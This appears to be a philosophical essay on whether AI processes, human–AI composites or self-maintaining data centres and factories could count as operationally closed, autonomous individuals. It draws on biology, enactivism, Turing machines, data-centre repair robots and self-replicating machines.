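Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that as humans and AI depend more on each other, the combination could become an individual on which natural selection acts as a whole. Their main precedent is the merger that produced complex cells, in which one microbe became the mitochondrion of another.

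Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that human–AI pairs would form a lineage only if the pair itself varied, reproduced and passed on its traits. AI systems that merely persist and get retrained, as today's large models do, can change which people do well, but they do not make the pairs into a lineage. That could happen if AI systems formed reproducing lineages of their own and entered partnerships with people, or if children inherited AI systems from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagined a simple version of the second route, in which someone copies algorithms from the parents' devices to a device assigned to the child. Neither partner would have to depend on the other for survival.

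So the composite could evolve without being closed. At present the dependence between a person and an AI process runs one way, since AI processes eventually stop without people, but people do not stop without AI. The company that lives off one model is the reverse case, because it is closed but need not leave any descendants. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, says that individuality has no single accepted criterion and lists operational closure as one of several, beside reproduction and selection. Shi is interested in a further kind, cognitive individuality, which he thinks no human–AI combination has yet shown.

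Comparing AI with organelles runs into three differences, and they do not all matter to the same question.

Unlike AI, organelles descend from free-living cells. This difference cannot rule out a closed whole that includes AI, because closure does not depend on how a network began. Rainey argues that evolution doesn't need a free-living ancestor either. What he calls an autogenic transition starts from something a lineage makes for itself and later passes on as part of its offspring. Free-living ancestry does explain why the symbiont series runs in one direction. The ancestor of the mitochondrion already maintained itself, and the host gradually took over that maintenance. An AI process has no self-maintenance to lose, and a sequence that began with AI and ended with a closed AI process would have to run the other way, for which the symbionts offer no precedent.

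The difference that bears on closure is that hosts die without their organelles, so the whole depends on the part. This dependence is not always strict in biology. Cultured algae can lose the nitroplast when supplied with nitrogen, according to Sørensen and colleagues. In the open sea, where nitrogen is scarce, the alga depends on the nitroplast. A company that would go bankrupt in its present market without its model depends on the model in much the same way, but human beings as organisms do not.

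Organelles also reproduce together with their hosts. The composite needs some such arrangement to evolve, but not to be closed, since adult heart muscle cells rarely divide and still depend on their mitochondria. Companies fit this condition poorly, because they compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. Rainey thinks AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were held in a portable system that its owners could copy to a new site, where it would recruit new staff and reproduce the parent firm. In the conference abstract *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt sees no reason to think that such transitions are limited to biological life. Others doubt that the framework suits societies at all. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human social evolution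 may include major transitions but not transitions to new individuals.

Rainey warns about which partner would control a human–AI composite. In the complex cell, the archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, which regulates the rest, and the bacterium's became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genome. Selection on the composite would not depend on which partner had made the other, so people could end up in the position of the mitochondria. A map of enabling relations would not reveal this, because it would show a cell and its mitochondria depending on each other whichever of them governed.

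## Weighing the comparison with nervous systems

An animal's nervous system controls much of the body that sustains it, but it cannot last long alone. If blood stops reaching the brain, a person loses consciousness within about ten seconds, and brain cells start to die within minutes. The lungs add oxygen to the blood, the liver keeps up its sugar level and the kidneys remove waste. Enactivists still call the nervous system operationally closed. If they are right, a network can be closed at its own level while something else powers and repairs it, and a running program might be closed in the same way.

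The comparison with nervous systems is the argument for closure in software that enactivists will find hardest to answer, because they supplied its premise. In *Making sense of sense making*, Thompson and Stapleton (2009) explain why the nervous system needs a wider concept than autopoiesis. An autopoietic network has to produce itself as a bounded thing in space. Single cells do this, and perhaps whole animals do, but nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies do not. Thompson and Stapleton conclude that cognition depends on autonomy rather than on autopoiesis, and that "nothing in principle rules out" other ways of being autonomous. A program does not produce a boundary in space either, so on this view the lack of one cannot count against its autonomy.

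### Nerve cells and their activity

"The nervous system" can mean a collection of cells or the activity that passes among them, and the result of comparing it with software depends on which is meant.

Most of a person's neurons last a lifetime, and each keeps rebuilding its own proteins and membranes from materials that the blood delivers. Neurons and their neighbouring support cells do most of this upkeep, while the rest of the body mainly provides supplies. Like the microsporidian parasites, neurons import energy and build their own working parts. Chips do not build their own parts, so the comparison with a nervous system, considered as a collection of cells, does not support the idea that software on repaired hardware could be closed.

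Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* describes the nervous system as a closed network of activity, in which a change in one neuron's activity always leads to a change in the activity of others. The metabolism that rebuilds the neurons is not part of this network. It maintains the structures in which the activity takes place, much as technicians maintain the chips on which a computation runs. The comparison with software is much closer for this activity than for the upkeep of the neurons.

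But this definition requires only that one neuron's activity change another's, whereas operational closure requires that some of the activity would stop without the rest. Some neurons keep firing rhythmically when isolated from all others, so their neighbours alter the rhythm without enabling it. Others fall silent without input. Experiments, rather than the 1980 definition, are therefore needed to determine whether the activity of a whole nervous system forms a closed network of enabling relations.

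### A Turing machine and its tape

Villalobos and Dewhurst set out to show that a physical computer can meet the criteria by which enactivists call the nervous system autonomous. Enactivists have had two reasons to resist this. The first is that computation seems to require representations, inner states that stand for things outside, and enactivists hold that basic cognition does not involve them. Villalobos and Dewhurst avoid this problem with a mechanistic account, on which a physical system can compute by transforming its states systematically, whether or not those states represent anything. The second is that computers seem to be controlled from outside. Thompson's example is a cash machine, which he contrasts with a cell, an ant colony and a human being.

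Villalobos and Dewhurst build their case on a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads and writes on the tape, and a control unit whose rules determine the next step. They follow a 1998 paper by A. J. Wells in treating the head and the control unit as the agent and the tape as its environment. They do so because Alan Turing based the design, which he published in 1936, on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and the paper is not part of the person. Textbooks, by contrast, usually treat the tape as part of the machine, like a computer's memory.

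The argument for closure then takes three steps:

1. What the head reads determines what it writes and which way it moves.
2. What it writes and where it moves determine what it reads next.
3. The machine therefore forms a circuit with its tape, as an animal does with its surroundings by sensing and moving.

To show that not every machine meets this condition, Villalobos and Dewhurst describe one that reads from one tape and writes on another. What it writes never affects what it reads, so it has an entry and an exit, like a thermostat with its sensor in one house and its heater in another. An ordinary Turing machine has neither, because it reads and writes on the same tape.

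Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the power supply as an enabling condition outside this circuit. They compare it to the air a person breathes while doing sums, which is necessary for the calculation but not part of it. This is the important step for anyone who thinks that outside maintenance rules out closure, because it would make the whole data centre, including its staff, an enabling condition too.

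The circuit is nevertheless one of influence, as the removal test shows. Suppose a machine's only rule is to replace the digit it reads, 0 or 1, with the other and stay on the same square. If someone jams the pen, the machine keeps reading the same digit. The jam changes what the machine reads but does not stop it reading, so there is no arrow from writing to reading.

A second machine prints a mark on the next square, moves there and reads it, and halts whenever it reads a blank. If its pen jams, the next square stays blank and the reading stops too. If its reading is disabled, the printing stops. Reading and writing therefore enable each other. Both machines satisfy Villalobos and Dewhurst's description, but only the second is operationally closed in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense. It is closed because of its rule about blanks, just as the agent that exits without a task depends on its notes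 because of a line of code. If the rule were to move on past blanks, the machine would keep reading with a jammed pen.

Villalobos and Dewhurst have a fair answer to the objection that mere influence is too weak to count as closure. They apply the standard that Thompson set in 2007 for the nervous system's cycle of sensing and moving, which is also a circuit of influence. An enactivist who rejects the Turing machine on this ground has to give a better reason for calling the nervous system closed.

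### Instructions and triggers

Enactivists also require self-determination, which means that a system's own makeup, rather than outside instructions, determines how it responds. Villalobos and Dewhurst trace this idea to Maturana, who thought that nothing outside a system can ever instruct it. For example, pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but how the recorder is built determines what the button does.

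A machine's design also determines how the digits on the tape affect it. If the head reads with a light-sensitive plate, the plate's threshold determines which marks are too faint to register. When it reads a 0, one machine will erase it, write a 1 and move up the tape, while another will leave it alone and move down. Villalobos and Dewhurst anticipate the objection that a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other, reads its instructions from the tape. They answer that the same instructions would not control a machine with a different design, and that they need only some machines to qualify.

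For Maturana, everything is structurally determined. A phone's screen responds to the touch of a finger and a marble table does not, and in both cases the object's structure determines what happens. A condition that everything meets cannot distinguish a nervous system from a cash machine. Villalobos and Dewhurst may be right that enactive self-determination, when spelled out, amounts to structural determination, but then it adds nothing to the definition of autonomy.

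Thompson seems to want something stronger. In a discussion with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini under his blog post, Thompson returns to the bacterium for which sugar is food, and adds that its metabolism also makes heavy metals something to avoid. No digit on the tape helps or harms an ordinary Turing machine, because the machine's survival does not depend on what it reads.

### A machine that finds its own fuel

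Villalobos and Dewhurst recognize that their machine's continued operation has to depend on what it computes. Engineers usually keep a computer's energy supply independent of its results, so that a wrong answer does not cut the power. Villalobos and Dewhurst regard this as a choice that suits users, and nothing in the theory of computation requires it. They imagine a Turing machine that moves around, runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more of it, so its computations and its energy supply depend on each other.

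In a University of Sheffield blog post about the paper, Dewhurst grants that existing computers rely on people for maintenance and energy and play no direct part in their own upkeep. He calls this a pragmatic feature of their design. He imagines a machine that also maintains its own physical structure, and says it would be precarious in the same way as living things. The post ends with a film of robots that the British cyberneticist W. Grey Walter built in the late 1940s. These small wheeled machines steered by light and could return to a hutch to recharge.

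The fuel-seeking machine passes the removal test, and no programmer could delete its need for energy, because that need comes from physics. In these respects it does better than most of the software examples. But it does no better than the robot vacuum cleaner, because it renews its supplies but not its worn parts. Dewhurst's version would repair those parts, but he doesn't explain how, and assuming that a machine can repair itself is a far larger assumption than assuming that it can find fuel.

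The paper also relies on two different loops, one through the tape that makes the machine closed and one through the fuel that makes it precarious. Enactive autonomy requires a single network with both properties. The fuel loop has both, but it includes the energy supply that Villalobos and Dewhurst had placed outside the computation. The machine's closure therefore depends on its doing part of its own maintenance, so the example does not support closure for a program whose operator pays the electricity bill.

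Villalobos and Dewhurst offer this example only as modest support for the conceptual possibility of a precarious computer, and they leave aside the norms, purposes and individuality that enactivists connect with precariousness. They take no position on whether minds are computational or whether enactivism is right. They aim to show that computation and autonomy are compatible, and they acknowledge that enactivists could still reject computational theories of mind for other reasons, such as the role of experience.

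### Models and instances

Di Paolo and Thompson remark that a model of an autonomous system is no more autonomous than a model of a river is a river. This does not rule out autonomy in all such machines, because they define a model as a system that has some of the properties of an autonomous system, the ones that matter in a given context, and do not say that everything a computer does is a model. Although a simulated bacterium does not eat, a program that adds two numbers does add them.

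It matters whether the processes in the loop are real or depicted. When an agent in a simulated world dies at zero power, the power is a number that represents something else. The scheduler and the controller manager of a self-managing cluster are real processes that restart each other, and one stops for good without the other. The fuel-seeking machine would burn actual fuel. Di Paolo and Thompson suggest that a full model of autonomy may require a material system whose processes really stand in relations of precarious closure, and this machine would come close to being such a system. So the river comparison rules out simulated organisms but not the physical machine.

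Others disagree about how much the argument achieves. In *Strange (mental) machines*, a paper on artificial life, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) accept from Villalobos and Dewhurst that computation need not involve representation and does not conflict with autonomy. But they also show how little it takes to describe something as computing. Their example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates a steam engine. Mathematicians can describe what it does as a sequence of operations, although it does no calculating, and a governor that did calculate each adjustment would work far worse. They argue that any process regular enough to keep an organism alive has a computational description. Sharing such a description is therefore weak evidence that a nervous system and a computer are alike in any other way.

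Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues also question the enactive account of norms, which Villalobos and Dewhurst had left alone. Enactivists hold that a precarious system evaluates its own condition as better or worse. If a mechanism evaluates by changing its structure, and something must then evaluate that change, the evaluations never end. If blind mechanisms can evaluate unaided, it is unclear what talk of meaning adds. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues propose the term "protocognitive" for the intelligent behaviour of closed systems that are not alive, such as certain chemical reactions and patterns in the Game of Life, and keep "cognitive" for organisms. A fuel-seeking computer's behaviour would presumably count as protocognitive.

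Casper and Artese (2020) take the opposing side in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, published in *Adaptive Behavior*. Their paper is about the limits of what computationalism can contribute to "post-cognitivist" science, a label that covers enactivism among other approaches. Villalobos and Dewhurst do not appear to have published a reply. Goncalves has since supported the compatibility claim in a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Central European University, arguing that enactivism is not fundamentally at odds with computationalism. Goncalves defends the version of enactivism that starts from biological autonomy, which is the version that raises the most difficulties for software.

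### Habits that keep themselves going

Xabier Barandiaran, who with Almendros denied that language models are agents, thinks enactivists have misidentified the nervous system's closure. On the early account, neurons form a closed network that the surroundings only disturb. Yet enactivists also hold that perception depends on the loop from an animal's movements through the world and back to its senses. If that loop is essential to the mind, a closure that leaves out the world cannot be the important one.

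His example of the problem is Bittorio, which Varela, Thompson and Rosch used in *The Embodied Mind* to illustrate closure. Bittorio is a ring of cells. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on the states of other cells. The ring moves through a random scatter of ones and zeros that can flip the cells they touch, and its rules make it change course after an odd number of disturbances in a row. But Bittorio cannot affect its surroundings, so it has no loop of sensing and moving.

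Barandiaran and his colleagues simulated a robot whose movements change what it senses. It steers towards a light on two wheels, controlled by two linked oscillators that represent the sensory and motor parts of a very simple brain. The researchers let the robot move freely, recorded everything its sensors registered, and played the recording to an identical robot. Tiny differences in the second robot's starting state, or a little noise, made its internal activity wander over almost the whole range of possible states. The freely moving robot's activity kept to a narrow, distinctive pattern despite noise, because the robot could correct for the noise by moving.

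Playing the recording removes the path from movement back to sensing but leaves the input in place, and the pattern disappears. In the simulation, therefore, the movement enables the pattern that produces it. Because this is a model, it shows that such a loop is coherent, but not that brains contain one.

Barandiaran proposes habits as the real-life version. Each time someone performs a habit, the neural connections that produced it grow stronger, which makes another performance more likely. If the person stops for long enough, the connections weaken and the habit fades. The habit can therefore sustain itself over months or years, while metabolism sustains the neurons. Barandiaran does not think that the norms of habits reduce to those of metabolism. Mastering backgammon takes a great deal of thought and does nothing for survival, and a smoker's habit persists even though it harms the body.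 He also follows William James, who called animals bundles of habits, and holds that habits support and compete with one another. In his view, a mental life begins when keeping the whole bundle coherent becomes the main thing that regulates behaviour.

The argument from the nervous system is strongest for habits, because a habit is a pattern that lasts by recurring, not a structure that anyone has to manufacture. An instruction that an agent copies into each day's notes is a simple equivalent in software.

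A closer equivalent would involve the weights. Suppose an operator trains an agent every night on transcripts of its own work, and the agent has picked up a tendency to read the error log first. Each day's transcripts contain more examples of this, and training on them strengthens the tendency. Neural networks store many skills in the same weights, so training on new material tends to erode skills that no longer appear in it, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If the operator blocked access to the log for several months and kept up the training, the tendency would probably fade. If the operator instead edited the tendency out of the weights, new transcripts would no longer contain examples to restore it.

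The tendency and its trace in the weights would then enable each other, and neither would survive without the other. The tendency is fragile because of the way networks store what they learn, not because anyone wrote a rule to make it fade. Outside maintenance doesn't prevent this kind of closure. Technicians could replace every chip in the building during those months without affecting the result, just as a person's habits survive the constant replacement of the proteins in their neurons.

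This closure is limited, though, because only the tendency is closed, and the agent would carry on with a different way of starting work. The tendency can also fade only while the operator chooses to run training. If training stops, the weights keep the tendency for as long as the file lasts, whereas a person's neural connections keep changing whether or not anyone intends it. The tendency is also a single habit, while Barandiaran has in mind a bundle of interlocking habits.

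### What the body gets in return

The body feeds the nervous system and also depends on it. A group of cells in the brainstem sends the signals that make the breathing muscles contract. If those cells stop, breathing stops, and without oxygen the cells cannot start again. Brainstem activity and breathing enable each other, and each would end within minutes without the other. The heart, however, has its own pacemaker. Nerves speed it up and slow it down, but a transplanted heart beats after surgeons have cut its nerves, so the relation between the nerves and the heartbeat is contextual.

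Paths of enabling arrows run in both directions between the nervous system and the body, so the two belong to a single closed system, as *Buchnera* and its aphid do. Outside help can remove the body's dependence on the nervous system. A ventilator keeps a patient breathing when the brainstem has failed. Biologists have also produced hydras, small freshwater animals, without nerve cells. These hydras cannot catch food, but they live, grow and reproduce if someone feeds them by hand. That person takes over the enabling role that the nervous system has in the wild.

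A data centre depends on an AI process far less than an animal depends on its nerves. Power, cooling and repairs continue when an operator deletes an agent, and another program can use the freed machine a second later. No animal can replace its nervous system, but even a company that depends on the income from one model can switch to another.

An enactivist can use this difference to resist the argument, but that changes the enactivist's claim. A network can be closed and precarious without supporting whatever supports it. So if neural activity is closed at its own level, it would still be closed if it did nothing for the body, and a pattern in software could be closed in the same way. If the nervous system's role in keeping its own cells alive is what matters instead, then the closed system is the whole animal, and it has to be compared with a program and its machines together. A program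 would be in the brainstem's position if it ran the pumps that cooled its own chips and nothing else could take over.

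## Judging systems that would maintain their own infrastructure

An AI process that ran its own cooling pumps would take over a small part of the upkeep from the technicians. Beyond that, software could repair other software, robots could fit replacement parts, and a plant could make some of those parts, or all of them including the chips. The table gives a verdict on each of these four further cases, assuming that the AI process directs the work and that no person or other program would step in if it stopped.

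| Case | Does the AI process belong to a closed network? | Which structures does the network renew? | What arrives from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that repairs software | Yes, if the programs need one another, but the network contains no hardware | Files and programs in memory | All the hardware and all its repairs |
| Robots that fit replacement parts | Yes, if robots also repair the robots | The fleet of servers and the fleet of robots, but no single part | Every part, ready-made |
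| A plant that makes some of its parts | Yes, if what it makes helps to keep the computers running | The parts it makes, where those parts help to make or fit others | The remaining parts, such as chips |
| A plant that makes all of its parts | Yes | All of them | Energy and raw materials |

### Software that repairs software

In a self-managing Kubernetes cluster, the control programs already replace one another when they fail, while people maintain the machines they run on.

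AI models now do a great deal of software work, at least by their developers' own figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings made by its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

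These figures measure who does the work, but closure depends on what would stop if Claude didn't do it. If Claude wrote no more code, Anthropic's engineers would have to write it themselves, as they did until early 2025. Development would slow, probably by a lot, but the copies of Claude already serving customers would keep running. For now, the relation looks contextual. It would become an enabling relation if the code grew so large or so strange that the staff could no longer maintain it without a model. Code for building the next model doesn't count towards upkeep, because it helps produce a successor rather than keeping the current model running.

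Code stops working because its surroundings change, not because it wears out. An update to a shared library, for example, may remove a function that the program calls. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* bases its "maintenance closure" on this kind of failure. The scale scores ten abilities, such as planning, memory and tool use, from 0 to 1 and combines the scores into an index, their weighted geometric mean. To reach the level called "self-improving AI", a system has to keep at least 80 per cent of its starting index for seven days while testers alter interfaces and libraries and nobody patches it.

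Technicians could replace every fan in the building during that week without affecting the result, since the definition covers only changes in software. The scale includes a score for robots, but it is optional at every level and has no weight for software-only agents. An agent could therefore reach the top level, "full AGI", which requires maintenance closure, without doing anything to the hardware it runs on. Conversely, a plant that made all its own parts but scored 0.40 on the tasks after an interface changed would not have maintenance closure.

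The same scale defines "expansion closure", which requires a system to find and install a new tool that improves its performance. The improvement must disappear when testers disable the tool. This resembles the removal test for enabling relations, but it shows that the improvement depends on the tool, not that the system would stop without it.

### Robots that fit replacement parts

Data centres have begun to try out repair robots. In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues at Microsoft Research define a self-maintaining system as one in which software controls robots that carry out hardware maintenance and repairs automatically. They grade automation from level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to level 4, where every repair in the data centre happens without human supervision. They were working between levels 2 and 3, where robots do particular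 tasks with some supervision, and judged that running a whole data centre this way was many years off.

When a network link between machines fails, a technician usually pulls out the transceiver, the plug that converts electrical signals to light, waits a few seconds and puts it back. If that doesn't work, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre. If the link still fails, the technician replaces the transceiver and the cable, and as a last step the network card or switch. A repair usually takes days, though staff deal with urgent ones within hours.

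Hong and colleagues built one robot that grips and reseats a transceiver and another that cleans and inspects it. The cleaning robot inspects an eight-fibre cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and signals for human help if it cannot get the cable clean. In later tests, a two-armed Microsoft system moved loose cables aside with one arm and inserted a transceiver with the other. Robots may also prevent some faults, because technicians can disturb neighbouring links when they push cables aside to reach a part.

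TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, reports that Meta is testing robots from three manufacturers in working data centres, on jobs such as swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware. People still supervise the delicate work, according to tbreak. Meta is also trying out an inventory robot for inspections, but it cannot tell red indicator lights from green ones, so staff have to check some of them. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* refers to robots replacing up to 80 per cent of the human workload, but that figure comes from one worker's fears and is not a measurement of the robots' work. The robot dogs that Fortune (2026) describes in data centres only patrol.

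Suppose that such robots did all the repairs, under the direction of an AI process that ran on the servers they repaired. An observer could then list three processes:

- the AI process assigns repairs to the robots,
- the robots replace failed parts in the servers, and
- the robots replace failed parts in one another.

If the AI process stops, both kinds of repair stop. If the servers are not repaired, the AI process stops once enough of them have failed. If the robots are not repaired, they wear out and both kinds of repair stop. The AI process, the server repairs and the robot repairs therefore form a closed network. The network is also precarious, because of wear rather than a stopping rule. If the observer removed the robots and left all outside support in place, lorries would keep delivering spare parts, but nobody would fit them.

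Robots repairing other robots is the part furthest from working. Hong and colleagues prefer small robots that share common parts, partly because these are easier to maintain, and they want to avoid today's data-centre technicians becoming technicians for the robots. If that happened, people would still be maintaining the system indirectly, so it would not be operationally closed.

The problem is harder to avoid in orbit, where people cannot easily visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats robotic servicing as the normal way to maintain an orbital data centre, but lists robots that can recover other robots as something engineers still have to develop. In its plans, visiting vehicles would replace the robots on site. At gigawatt scale, the plans still include warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff.

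Whether the robots would also achieve closure of constraints depends on the scale of description. At the level of fleets, the robots and servers would help maintain each other, since the robots would renew the servers and the servers would direct the renewal of the robots. Replacing individual parts maintains a fleet, just as replacing individual enzymes maintains a cell's supply of them. At the level of individual chips, there would be no closure, because nothing in the building makes chips, and the site would gradually fail once its spares ran out.

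Other engineers use similar words more loosely. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) proposes "self-maintainability" for automated laboratories, meaning a system's ability to keep itself working effectively despite worn equipment, used-up materials and outside disturbances. This is closer to upkeep than maintenance closure is, because it includes wear. In its example, though, a scientist still issues instructions, such as when to replace the liquid in which cells grow, and the laboratory exists to carry them out.

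### Robots that take parts from other machines

Some robots can rebuild themselves without a separate repair crew. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2025) describes a robot made of identical bars. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can extend to 43, and has a magnet at each end for attaching to other bars. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, which moves by toppling. A tetrahedron that picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick moved down a slope more than 66 per cent faster.

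Wyder and colleagues also tested whether the robot could replace a failed part. Each bar contracts and detaches when its battery falls below a critical level. The tetrahedron attached to a spare bar nearby, and the dead bar then detached and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice, picked up the spare and kept walking. The sequence took about six minutes.

People controlled the robots from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The team also simulated bars moving at random, and no tetrahedron formed in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. Forming one was hard even for a person. The researchers made 37 attempts while they were still changing the test track and the operator was learning the controls. After the final adjustment to the track, the first success came on the sixth attempt.

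Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. A robot may get physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in energy and material only as robots or robot parts. The second condition makes the comparison with metabolism misleading, because a cell builds its own working parts, whereas this robot takes in finished bars. Each bar has motors, a controller and batteries, and is made from more than 200 dollars' worth of purchased materials. If robots live by consuming other robots, the number of working bars can only fall unless a factory adds more. The team acknowledge this when they write that such robots could sustain themselves "given a continued supply of robot material".

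The robot also fails the test of enabling relations. The bars hold the tetrahedron in shape but don't depend on that shape themselves. The robot does nothing to recharge or repair its bars, so one that comes loose and lies on the carpet lasts at least as long as one still attached. Wyder and colleagues have shown that a machine can swap its own parts, which ordinary robots cannot do and the data-centre case requires.

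### Manufacturing closure

Engineers have studied machines that make their own parts since the late 1940s, when John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine carries a description of itself, the description seems to need a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this with the double use of a description that Hintze's text genomes share. His design has four parts:

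- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies,
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it,
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order, and
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier copies it as it is.

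Von Neumann showed how a machine could carry and copy the instructions for building itself, but not how it could make its own parts. One version of his self-reproducing machine assembles ready-made parts from a store. Another is a pattern on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, where nothing wears out.

NASA took up that problem in a 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The study proposed landing a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon, where it would mine the soil, run on sunlight and build a copy of itself in about a year. NASA never built it, but the study's account of closure is still useful. To be closed, a factory must be able to make every kind of part it needs, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that makes 15 pumps a year while 20 wear out meets the first condition but fails the third, so it will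 shrink even if it can make every kind of part.

According to the study, earlier work on manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 per cent of parts could be made locally. The rest would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings, which the study calls "vitamin parts". Unlike a vitamin, which is a small molecule, a chip is a complicated structure that someone else has built.

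Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA study, and Ralph Merkle surveyed the field in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They map possible designs along 137 dimensions, which suggests that the term "self-replicating" is not very informative by itself. The field is mainly about copying, but a plant can be closed without copying itself, just as a mule can be closed without breeding.

Factories are starting to use AI-controlled robots to assemble the computers that AI runs on. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* ("machines that make machines"), a Russian report, describes a 2026 trial by the chip company Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn. The robots assembled trays that technicians use to test servers before delivery. They successfully fitted a power bar, which needs screws at 16 points, in more than 95 per cent of attempts, against a target of 99.5 per cent. They connected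 a cable successfully in 90 to 95 per cent of attempts. Each cable took about 40 seconds, against a target of 72 seconds for all four. If failures are independent, the chance of connecting all four correctly is between 66 and 81 per cent. Nvidia does not consider the technology ready for mass use.

The robots in this trial assembled parts made elsewhere, so the trial brings a plant closer to assembling its own computers but not to making the parts. Nothing in the trial shows the servers running the robots' maintenance.

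### A plant that makes 95 per cent of its parts

A hypothetical plant has 1,000 tonnes of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. An AI process on the site directs the machines that make and fit replacements. The plant makes 95 of the 100 tonnes it needs each year, including frames, pipes, motors, pumps and parts for its machine tools. It buys the other 5 tonnes, which are chips and the circuit boards that carry them. Its manufacturing closure is 95 per cent by mass.

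The percentage of its needs that a plant makes itself depends on the unit of measurement. If the plant spends 60 million dollars a year on bought-in electronics and the parts it makes would cost 30 million on the open market, then by cost it makes only a third of what it needs.

Neither percentage predicts how long the plant would last by itself. Suppose making a replacement requires 20 different machines, the plant has one of each, and each machine has one electronic controller with a failure rate of 10 per cent a year. If the chip supplier closes and there are no spares, the average time until the first controller fails is six months. The chance that all 20 still work after a year is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. Production probably stops within the year, although the plant can still make 95 per cent of its mass. A plant that made its own chips but bought steel frames might reach only 60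 per cent by mass, but it could run for decades before a frame failed.

The percentage doesn't determine whether the plant is closed either. The plant's machine tools cut replacement parts for one another, so they form a closed set, and they would even if the plant bought everything else. Two lathes that cut new spindles for each other are enough, even if the spindles make up 1 per cent of the plant's mass. If the imported 5 tonnes instead included all the parts for the machine tools, and the 95 tonnes made in the plant were shelving and paving, manufacturing closure would still be 95 per cent. But nothing made in the plant would renew the tools, so pruning the diagram would leave nothing.

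In the original plant, the chips steer the machine tools, but nothing on the site renews them, so by Montévil and Mossio's definition they count as part of the surroundings. The AI process that runs on the chips does belong to the loop, because the plant's pumps and cables keep it running and it directs the replacement of both. So the plant is closed and its network of processes includes the program, but the chips the program runs on are made in someone else's factory.

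### A plant that makes everything

If the plant also made its chips and power equipment, it would satisfy both definitions of closure, even if it bought its electricity from the grid.

No one has built, or is building, a software-run plant that makes all its own parts, including its chips. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and each contains more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. Apart from organisms, the smallest system that makes all its own parts today is probably a large portion of the world's industry, together with the people who work in it. That system is a larger closed whole, like a company that supports itself with income from its model, and no program directs it.

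A plant would be easier to close if it used older, simpler chips, which are enough to control a pump or a lathe. The large models of 2026 could not run on those chips at a useful speed, so the closed plant that is easiest to build might contain no AI in the modern sense. The definition of closure does not require intelligence, and a bacterium maintains itself with a few hundred or a few thousand genes.

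### Is the plant closed, or the program?

The closed unit would be the plant, not the software, so an AI process would still not be closed. In every case that includes hardware, the loop runs through machines that do physical work, and the program alone is no more closed than the brainstem is without the lungs. This leaves open whether the program is a member of the closed network, which is the more important question for understanding which parts would keep which others going.

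The AI process is part of the loop only if nothing else would direct the upkeep. If the plant's designers included a simple backup controller that could run the repairs, the AI process would no longer be part of it. Chatbots serving paying customers from the same building would also be outside the loop, unless their fees paid for something the plant needed but could not make.

### The objection from design

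A different reply is that people would have designed the plant and given it its aims, so it would be repairing itself on their behalf, however well it did so. Jaeger argues more generally that an algorithm's goals "are ultimately always imposed from outside", because a person or an organisation provides its instructions, objectives and computing environment. An organism's basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Jaeger thinks a program could avoid having its goals imposed only if it generated its own hardware according to its own goals and specifications. That would require a way of giving a program natural agency, a kind of computing without a strict division between hardware and software, and materials far easier to reconfigure than present ones. He doubts that anyone will provide these soon, if at all.

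A system that people designed can still be operationally closed, because closure does not depend on how a network began. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium whose genome they had designed on a computer, made chemically and put into a living cell of a related species. They chose its 473 genes, taking the sequences largely from a natural bacterium. The cell can grow and divide, and it builds its own ribosomes and membrane as other cells do. Hardly anyone would deny that its metabolism is its own just because people designed its genome.

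If the plant could run for only a few months before an engineer had to correct a fault in its plans, its network would depend on ongoing design work from outside, which is different from depending on supplies or repair. We could test for this by withdrawing the designers and seeing how long the plant keeps running. Most present systems would do badly because new hardware often needs bug fixes and security patches, but a plant that stopped changing would need fewer of them.

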